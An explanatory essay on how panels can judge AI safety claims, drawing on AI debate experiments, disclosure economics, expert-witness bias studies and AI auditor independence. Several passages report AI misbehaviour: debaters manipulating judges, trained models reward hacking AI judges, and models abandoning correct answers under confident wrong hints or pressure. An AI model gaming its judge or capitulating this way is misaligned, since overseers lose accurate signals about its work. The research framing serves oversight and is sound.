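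Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A suspect's accuser who would normally win half the time would win about 59% of the time by using manipulation, and about 41% if the opponent used it instead. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. There is good evidence that the techniques work as a group, but not enough to identify which ones do.

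The researchers tested each manipulated dialogue in advance on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated another. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of manipulation that had already worked on an AI judge, and a typical first attempt might do less. This limitation matters less than it might because a debater trained to win would go through a similar selection.

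Two other features of the design matter more. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original version and couldn't object to the jargon or point out the fallacy. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on the opponent being able to do this. The experiment shows that manipulation works when nobody points it out, and it may overstate the danger in a live hearing. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, which may have persuaded some judges more than the length did.

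Only 30% of judges who saw a manipulated debate could say which side was manipulative, and 11% could name the technique. The 88 who identified the manipulative side chose that side's suspect 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or judges who already disliked an argument may have been quicker to call it manipulative.

Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two pairs. Alternating who speaks first, as with experts in English courts, is still an easy precaution, even if the true effect is much smaller than 22 points.

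### When the critic has to be better than the judge

A judge gains nothing from a critic who is no better than the judge at finding mistakes. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of models, each with a debater stronger than the judge. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, so neither copy had to defend a position it assessed as false. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

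Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairs and made no difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.) Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the other two pairs. For example, when OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31% and mostly summarised what the critic had said.

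The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed together. Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis. They also found that rebuttals added almost nothing. A judge who had seen one independent criticism did as well as a judge who had seen the full debate.

Rebuttals may matter more when models learn from the verdicts. Developers often train a model by having another model judge its answers and rewarding the answers that the judge rates highly. The trained model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, tested whether adding an opponent prevents this on mathematics problems with known answers. With a lone judge, the model's reward kept rising while its true accuracy soon peaked and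 then fell. With debate, both rose. The team then weakened the judge. Without a rebuttal, the critic could easily sway the weakened judge. When the first debater could answer the critic, the weakened judge came close to the accuracy that the normal judge had achieved without a rebuttal.

Debate doesn't remove the problem, though. In *Research update*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. The debaters became more accurate on mathematics problems but also learned to exploit the judge. The researchers could separate the two effects because they knew the correct answers, but an outsider who saw only the verdicts could not have.

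### Automated hearings

In some evaluation methods, AI models fill every role in the hearing. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024), models act as advocates, judge and jurors to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. The judge scores each advocate from 1 to 20 for relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, reasoning and response to the opponent. The jurors have invented biographies as a retired professor of ethics, a young environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur.

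Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, reports how often two versions of the system chose the answer people had preferred on MT-Bench, a standard test built from chatbot conversations. When several advocates each spoke once, the system did so 85.1% of the time. When one advocate for each answer spoke over several rounds, it did so 86.3% of the time, and a rule for stopping early cut the cost by 40%. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single strong model already matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, so the extra roles may add only a little. If people prefer longer answers, a system that agrees with them will also favour length.

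Invented biographies also add little diversity. If the jurors run on the same model, they probably share most of its errors, whatever their professions.

AI jurors may agree too early, as the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proposes a way to detect this by recording the evidence that each model cites as well as its answer. Suppose two jurors start with different verdicts and cite four documents each, with two in common. If they have persuaded each other, they should end up citing more of the same documents. If their verdicts converge while the overlap shrinks, one of them has probably given in without a reason. When good arguments still lead to different answers, the system leaves the verdict open and reports which answers remain in dispute, what evidence is missing and which question would settle the matter, much like a joint report from opposing experts.

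Chang and Geng also tested how easily models abandon correct reasoning. They gave five models 500 school-level mathematics problems, each with a confident but wrong hint. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96.2% to 90.2%. A second model, which didn't know the right answers, then checked only whether the steps in Llama's reasoning supported its conclusion, and accuracy rose to 96.6%. Often Llama had worked out the correct answer and then changed it to agree with the hint. A lay panel could make a similar check, since it takes less expertise to notice that a conclusion doesn't match the reasoning than to solve the problem.

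However, a weak reviewer can make a model seem more reliable than it is. GPT-4o judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sensibly distinguished good criticism from bad, but the stronger GPT-5.2 examined the same responses and found that Claude often gave in to whoever was pressing it. Harsh criticism also made GPT-3.5 abandon more of its correct answers without fixing its mistakes. All five tested models are several generations old, and current ones may resist pressure better.

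Waites suggests giving automated reviewers different information. In his document-writing system, one model checks each draft against the sources, and another, which can't see the sources, judges whether the argument makes sense, so neither can just repeat the other's verdict. The first reviewer classified 52% of the drafts it checked as fabricated. Waites didn't compare this setup with an ordinary reviewer, and every role used the same family of models, so the separation is sensible but still needs testing.

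### What carries over to human auditors

Human auditors differ from AI debaters in ways that could make a hearing work better or worse. In most of the AI debates, a model argued against a copy of itself, so neither side had more skill or money, but a developer may face an auditor with a tenth of its staff. AI debaters often had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned, whereas an auditor can refuse to make a claim it thinks is false and may lose its reputation if it lies. The experiments were also short. Each debater in the Carro study had at most 300 words, and a session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes. A panel with a week and its own scientists would probably do better than 57.6%, but no experiment shows by how much.

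The most useful lesson is that the argument should end with something the panel can check. For example, one evaluator reported that a model had broken into 8 of 40 practice networks, and another reported 24 for the same model. If they disagree about what happened in their tests, they can compare results network by network until they find one on which they differ, and the panel can read the log for that network. A neutral official should confirm that the log is complete and unaltered, as software certified quotations in the hidden-story experiments. A dispute about whether a typical company would notice a failed attack still needs a new test, because no single log can show that.

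A panel could also test beforehand whether an auditor is likely to help. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. With human participants, the auditor and the panel members could separately review 20 old safety claims, half of which later proved wrong, and try to pick out the wrong ones. If the auditor does no better than the panel, the panel needs a different auditor. If the auditor does better but the members accept its false alarms as readily as its correct ones, they need more time or a technical adviser who will check the claims.

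To counter manipulation, debaters should have a full right of reply. Each should see the final version of the opponent's presentation before answering it, and should be able to translate its jargon for the panel. The panel could also ask each side which log, measurement or test result its conclusion depends on most. In the detective study, participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may only mean that the physical evidence was clearer in some of the stories, but the question is easy to ask.

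The results on juries suggest choosing members with different starting views and training, not just adding more members. Members should write down their verdicts and their confidence before they talk. Suppose that three of five members think a safeguard is adequate, each with 55% confidence, while the other two are 90% sure that it isn't. After an hour's discussion, all five call it adequate. If the panel reported only the final vote, readers wouldn't know that the two most confident members had changed their minds. The chair should ask those two what persuaded them. A test result would be a good reason to change their minds, but if they can't point to one, the panel should publish the original three-to-two split.

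## When a panel can learn the truth from interested parties

In most of the AI debates, both debaters knew the same facts, but a developer usually knows more than its critics and can keep quiet about anything that hurts its case. Economists have worked out when a panel can still learn the truth from such interested parties. Their models leave out a great deal, but the assumptions are explicit, so a panel can check which ones hold in its case.

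### When silence counts as bad news

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties brings out everything a decision-maker needs to know. They considered verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but not forge. They found that a panel may not need competition if it knows what evidence could exist, knows what the party wants, and draws the right conclusion when the party withholds evidence.

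Suppose a developer has measured its model's safety on a scale from 0 to 100. Every score is equally likely, and the panel knows that the measurement exists. If the panel took silence to mean an average score of 50, every developer above 50 would show its result. The developers still silent would then average 25, so those above 25 would show their results too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing it.

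Suppose the developer ran ten safety tests and reports seven passes. If the panel knows there were ten tests, it can infer that the other three failed, because a developer with an eighth pass would have reported it. The panel needs neither a rival party nor any knowledge of AI to make this inference.

The inference fails if the panel doesn't know how many tests were run. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes of earlier models, unravelling fails when a party may have more evidence and can't prove that it has none. Say that half of all developers run seven tests and half run ten, and that models pass each test 90% of the time. A developer with seven, eight or nine passes out of ten can report exactly seven and look like one that ran only seven tests and passed them all. If they all do this, the panel should expect a report of seven passes to omit about 0.85 failures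 on average. The developer with three failures then looks much safer than it is, while one that passed seven out of seven looks worse than it is and can't prove that it isn't hiding anything.

A rival that has the three missing results would solve the problem by showing them. The general condition, which the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica take from Milgrom and Roberts's work, is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. That party must also have the evidence. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, a panel can learn the truth with less prior knowledge and less skill at interpreting silence. But competition alone is not generally enough for a panel that lacks both.

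A developer and its critic may fail the condition even though their interests seem opposed. If the model is safe, the developer wants the panel to know, and if it is dangerous, the critic does. But if both sides' tests were worthless, neither may want to admit it, as with the two evaluators whose practice networks had solutions available online.

Unravelling also needs a panel that can respond to small differences. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines what happens when only a few decisions are possible. Suppose a panel can only approve or reject, and wants to approve models that pass at least seven tests out of ten. Developers with five to ten passes all prove only that they passed "at least five". If those six scores are equally common, the average is 7.5, and a panel that goes by the average approves them all. A developer with ten passes has no reason to prove its exact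 score, because it can't do better than approval. The panel can prevent this by announcing that it will read "at least five" as exactly five.

### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

In the ten-test example the evidence already exists, but often somebody has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates it, the model assumes that nobody can verify how hard an investigator worked or write a contract that pays for particular evidence, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

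Imagine a model that is available only to vetted customers. The panel can withdraw it, open it to everyone, or leave things as they are. Evidence of a serious flaw would justify withdrawal, and evidence of large benefits would justify opening it. If the panel receives both or neither, it changes nothing. Each search costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of finding solid evidence. A single investigator gets a bonus if the panel changes something:

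| | One search | Both searches |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on one side only, so the investigator gets the bonus | 50% | 50% |
| Evidence on both sides, so nothing changes | – | 25% |
| No evidence, so nothing changes | 50% | 25% |
| Cost to the investigator | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The second search doubles the cost without making the bonus more likely, because a second discovery would cancel the first. Neither a larger bonus nor any other set of payments for the three decisions helps, since at least one of the single searches always pays better than doing both.

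Using two advocates avoids this problem. One looks for flaws and the other for benefits, and each earns $40,000 if it wins, the first when the panel withdraws the model and the second when the panel opens it. Each wins when it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't, which happens 25% of the time. Each earns $10,000 on average, just enough to cover its search, so the panel gets both searches for an average of $20,000.

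If the first advocate finds a flaw early, the second can no longer hope to open the model to everyone, and has no reason to continue unless it is also paid for keeping things as they are. But an advocate could then collect that payment without doing any work. Beniers and colleagues suggest letting the advocates search in turn, so that the panel can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first found. In the example, $20,000 for preventing withdrawal would be enough. Searching in turn saves money but takes longer.

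The case for advocates is weaker if the panel can read an evaluator's logs and see which tests it ran, because the panel could then pay a neutral evaluator to run both sets. Beniers and colleagues also assume that advocates can't conceal their findings. An advocate with $40,000 depending on the verdict has a strong motive to conceal them, and pay affects experts in other ways too.

### Lies and evidence that nobody can check

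A log can be false, and for some important claims, such as a developer's account of why it trained a model in a certain way, there is nothing to inspect. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models parties who can lie but face worse consequences for bigger lies, such as greater harm to their reputation or heavier legal penalties. Adding a second party with opposed interests limits how far the first can exaggerate, but the second party also exaggerates in the other direction.

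They find that the second party helps the decision-maker if it loses enough by lying. As that loss grows, the mistakes the second party causes disappear, but it still restrains its opponent. This result depends on their assumptions about how people interpret unexpected claims, because the model allows many patterns of behaviour. In some of them, a very sceptical panel learns almost everything from one party and does worse with two. Still, the result is a reason to hold critics to the same standard as developers, because a critic who risks nothing by making wild accusations may leave the panel worse informed than if it had heard only the developer.

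*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports a laboratory test of two opposed experts. A group of people answered mathematics questions from a college entrance test, each with two possible answers. Before each question, two other participants, the experts, saw the correct answer and told the group which answer to choose. One expert earned 50 cents for every person who then answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every person who answered incorrectly. The group knew these payment rules but didn't know which expert was paid for correct answers.

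The group that heard from both experts did better than people who worked alone, although in theory it should have ignored them. It did better mainly because both experts sometimes told the truth and the group trusted answers the experts agreed on. Penalties for lying often helped too, and a small penalty could work as well as a large one. The smallest was $1, even though the deceptive expert could typically gain $5.50 from a successful lie. In another version, the experts gave reasons and replied to each other. The group improved more than it did without the reasons, even though the experts always recommended different answers.

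The last result is encouraging, but people can check a reason for a mathematical answer by doing some of the calculation. A panel would find it much harder to check a reason to think a model will behave well after release. Trusting experts who agree is also risky outside the laboratory, because they can share an interest in the same false answer.

### Unequal budgets and the cost of speaking up

A richer party can run more tests and choose the results that favour it most. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial hearing, in which the panel sees each side's most favourable evidence, with an ideal neutral investigation, which averages a sample of the evidence. It concludes that neither is always better.

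Suppose that each run of a test gives a danger score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, so the true average is 50. The developer runs the test nine times and shows its lowest score, which will be about 10 on average. A critic also runs it nine times and shows its highest, about 90. A panel that takes the midpoint gets 50 on average, with a typical error of 6.4 points, which is no worse than the 6.8 it would get by averaging all 18 runs. But if the critic can run the test only once, its score will be 50 on average and the midpoint will fall to about 30, making the model look much safer than it is even though neither side has lied.

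*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds the same weakness in criminal trials. For any given level of justice, the adversarial procedure costs society less, but each party's wealth limits how much it can investigate. A judge-led procedure lets the state decide how much to spend on both sides. Giving the critic money for eight more runs would solve the problem for an AI panel. So would telling the panel how many runs each side had made, because it could then correct for the difference.

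Disclosure can harm even a rich party. Rivals might learn from a published failed test how a developer trains its models, or criminals might learn how to misuse them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study parties who can conceal evidence but can't lie, and who may have no evidence. If neither disclosing nor concealing evidence directly harms the party that does it, the presence of another party doesn't change what each one discloses. If disclosing does, each party discloses less when there is another, even an opponent. A party whose evidence is only slightly favourable expects the other's evidence to move the panel's belief towards the truth anyway, so it conceals its own to avoid the harm. As a result, the panel can end up knowing less with two parties than with one.

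Penalties for concealment have the opposite effect. A party that hides a bad result then risks the other's evidence exposing part of the truth, which makes hiding less worthwhile, so each party's disclosures encourage the other's. Partly reducing the burden of disclosure isn't a safe substitute. Kartik and colleagues show that if disclosure is still a burden on balance, the reduction can make a panel that hears several parties worse off.

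### A panel that misreads the evidence

A panel that can't tell whether a party has shown everything may rely on the other side's questions. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) analyse this in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*. In their model, there may be one piece of evidence or two, and the second, if it exists, settles the dispute. When a witness presents only the first, the cross-examiner tries to show that the witness is hiding the second. The questioning sometimes makes an honest witness look dishonest.

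In this model, cross-examination alone shifts some of the risk of a wrong decision from the party asking the questions to the party answering them, without reducing the overall risk. It also makes good evidence less likely to win, so both sides are less willing to pay for an investigation and decisions get worse overall. If the witness's own side can then ask follow-up questions, the panel makes fewer mistakes with the evidence it has. But the parties still have less reason to gather evidence, so decisions could get better or worse overall.

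### Flaws that stay hidden

No questioning can reveal a flaw that neither side has found. The 50% chance of finding evidence in the advocates example could arise if two thirds of models had the flaw and a search found it three quarters of the time. When a search finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists is then:

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{1 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

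If neither side presents evidence of a flaw, the panel might call the model safe when there is still a one-in-three chance that it is dangerous. Suspecting a side that stays silent doesn't help here, because nobody is hiding anything. The panel needs to know how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one, and may have to order another search.

Parties can also agree to hide what they know. Suppose the rival that has evidence of the developer's three failures would gain $1 million by showing it, and the developer would lose $10 million. Both are better off if the developer pays the rival any amount between those two to stay silent. The payment could be a generous testing contract instead of a bribe. The panel then learns no more from two parties than it would from one, but it may be more confident because they agree.

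### Adversarial and judge-led hearings in the laboratory

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, analysed data from an experiment they had run with colleagues to compare adversarial and judge-led procedures. In the adversarial version, a referee stayed passive while two parties controlled the investigation and presented the facts. In the judge-led version, the referee ran the investigation and the parties were only witnesses. One party, "Mr Right", deserved to win, and the other, "Mr Wrong", had information that would discredit his own case.

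When only Mr Wrong knew about the damaging information, the judge-led procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. When Mr Right had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both. This makes sense, because an opponent with a clue knows what to ask and badly wants the answer, but without one he has no advantage over a referee.

Block and Parker looked at cases where the decisive fact never came out. The economist Hyun Song Shin had predicted that an adversarial hearing would still do well in such cases, because the decision-maker could draw conclusions from the better-informed party's silence. The referees didn't reason this way, and in adversarial hearings they tended more towards splitting the disputed money equally. A panel evaluating an AI model might be tempted to do the same by approving it with half the safeguards its critics want, which could be a poor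 compromise if the missing half would have prevented the harm.

The experiment suggests that an outside evaluator who has read the developer's logs should lead the questioning. If the evaluator has seen only the public report, the panel should lead and should have the power to demand documents.

### Rules for an AI panel

The most valuable rule is probably that developers must register each safety test before running it, recording the model version, the number of attempts and what counts as a pass. The panel would treat any registered test without a result as a failure, just as it counted three failures when it knew there had been ten tests. Outside evaluators should register their tests too, so that the panel can tell whether an alarming score was the only one or the worst of nine.

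A developer could get around a register in several ways. It could try tests informally and register only those it expects to pass, so an auditor should compare the register with the records of the computers that ran the model. It could add 90 easy tests to 10 harder ones, so that failing three of the harder ones still gives 97 passes out of 100. Or it could avoid looking for a flaw it would have to report. The panel can deal with the last two by setting a core list of tests in advance, reporting their results separately, and counting any the developer skips as failures.

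Developers should also have a duty to disclose failures they find outside the registered tests, with a penalty large enough to deter concealment. If hiding a failure is worth $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the fine must exceed $50 million to make hiding it unprofitable. Developers should be able to disclose dangerous details to the panel in confidence, so that disclosure harms them less and doesn't help criminals. In a laboratory study by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, participants disclosed almost everything when disclosure cost them little and they decided one after another rather than all at once. A panel could ask the parties for their results in turn, starting with the side that has the better results, so that each disclosure makes the next party's silence look worse.

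A developer could still pay a rival to keep quiet about a failure that isn't in any record. To learn about such a failure, the panel needs someone the two parties can't easily include in the deal, such as an employee who would receive a share of the fine. If the reward were 10% of a $50 million fine, the developer would have to offer every employee who knew about the failure more than $5 million to stay silent.

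## Experts and auditors paid by one side

Fines and test registers deter people who want to hide a known failure, but they do little about an expert who sincerely comes to read ambiguous evidence the client's way. Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of experts to reach conclusions that favour the side that hired them. It is hard to measure in real trials because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out. It is better to assign experts to clients at random, as researchers have done with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in the United States and with pollution auditors in India.

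### One set of case files, two employers

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests that courts use to judge how dangerous an offender is. In return, they had to come back and score case files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 returned three weeks later. A lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, telling half that he represented the prosecution and half that he represented the defence. He also hinted at future work if the job went well, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013).

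Everyone then scored the same three sex offenders, and some scored a fourth. The files came from real cases, but the lawyer was only pretending to work on one. Four participants guessed this, and the researchers discarded their scores.

One of the tests, the PCL-R, measures psychopathy and requires judgments about character, such as whether the offender is glib or superficially charming. Experts usually treat a total score of 30 or more as a danger sign. On the three main cases, participants who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if each pair had met in court. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, a gap that measurement error alone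 should produce less than 3% of the time.

The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the employer made no difference.

The other test, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. The difference on this test was smaller, and it was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. Palo Alto University attributes this to the test's structure, which leaves less to the expert's judgment. Convictions can be checked in the file, but slight leanings in the scoring of several character traits can add up to a very different total. Similarly, an AI evaluator has little freedom when counting successful break-ins and much more when deciding whether a model's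 written reasoning shows an intention to deceive.

Evaluators can report the same score differently depending on which side they usually work for. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators by Chevalier and colleagues. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred ways of reporting the score that made the risk look as low as possible. The survey doesn't show whether their clients had influenced them or they had chosen clients who shared their views.

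There is good evidence that experts choose which cases and sides to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence, and more likely to refuse such cases altogether. Stronger supporters were more willing to take them from either side. So in a real trial, the experts' prior views may already make their opinions differ, before any influence from the side that hired them.

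*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being on one side makes experts feel part of a team, and that they may then unconsciously give more weight to evidence that fits the team's position. This could explain why 15 minutes with a stranger mattered. The participants didn't recognise the bias in themselves. When Murrie and colleagues sent them their results, public employees thought private practitioners would be the vulnerable ones, and older experts blamed younger ones. A panel therefore learns very little by asking an evaluator whether the client has influenced the findings.

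The experiment had no group working for a neutral client, so it can't show which side's scores were further from a neutral expert's. Cross-examination, which the participants never faced, might have made them more careful, but a longtime client might have influenced them more than the lawyer did.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

If money and loyalty distort what experts report, changing how they are hired and paid might help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in Gujarat, an Indian state that requires heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the factory and the state's pollution board.

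The rules allowed the board to decertify dishonest auditors and barred any firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system for the two years of the experiment. The others got four changes:

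1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

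Near the end, the engineers also visited factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in the air, with most readings just below it. The engineers found 59% of them over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one, a fall of roughly 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how these firms behaved, rather than only attracting honest ones.

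About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, although capping a few very high readings in the comparison group reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The drop came mostly from cleaner waste water. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern fits the pollution board's practice of usually answering small violations with a letter or a citation and keeping closure warnings and power cuts mainly for the worst polluters.

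Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus and the checks on auditors' work may have had effects of their own. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditing firms whose work had recently been checked became more accurate even at factories under the old system. But the researchers didn't vary either change at random, and they expected some of the reforms to fail if introduced alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient even if their work was checked.

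The researchers tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### What AI evaluators depend on

AI evaluators in late 2026 mostly work under a system closer to Gujarat's old one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant private access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what comes out. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio cut the scope of its work. AEF-1,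 a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Evaluators can have a reason to please a developer even when it doesn't pay them. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI researchers who testified in New York, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who knows that a rival group could get the next early look at a model can feel pressure even if the developer never makes a threat.

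Other evaluators do have commercial ties. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. The two firms' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict of interest.

Working inside the company should help evaluators learn more. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The forensic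 experiment supports his concern, since its participants favoured their supposed employer after meeting them for only a few minutes.

Employees who talk to an evaluator may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe Balesni and Korbak have a reason to tell evaluators less.

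Critics also object to the evaluators' close ties to the companies and to each other. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces shared staff and funders across the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind AEF-1. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI, worked at the funder Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 dispute over AI risk.

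AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop a developer from rewarding evaluators with future access. Disclosure would fix the gaps in the employment check, but it wouldn't solve the access problem, because readers already know that evaluators want to be invited back.

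Some Trump administration officials have a different worry, which is that many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often fear that AI could cause human extinction. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that these ties had made such evaluators nearly unacceptable to the president, and that his former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

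One lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original AI debate proposal who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. METR told Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and it has said that it takes no funding from the leading developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to judging their models. These replies reasonably address money, timing and skill, but they don't address the charge of a shared ideology.

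The two accusations imply opposite errors, since an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill would probably make a model look safer than it is, and one who fears extinction would make it look more dangerous. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising its evidence, but a fair reviewer might have done the same, so METR's reviews don't show which pressure is stronger.

A version of the forensic experiment could measure both effects. Researchers could give the same test logs to evaluators from several organisations, tell half that a developer had commissioned the work and half that a regulator had, and compare how dangerous each half rated the system. A difference would show allegiance to the client. To look for effects of ideology, they could compare evaluators who have ties to effective altruism with similarly skilled ones who don't, although skill and ideology may be hard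 to separate.

### Pledges, laws and a standards body

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls on their most capable models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026).

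In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with the most lenient firm it can find, much as Gujarat's factories could.

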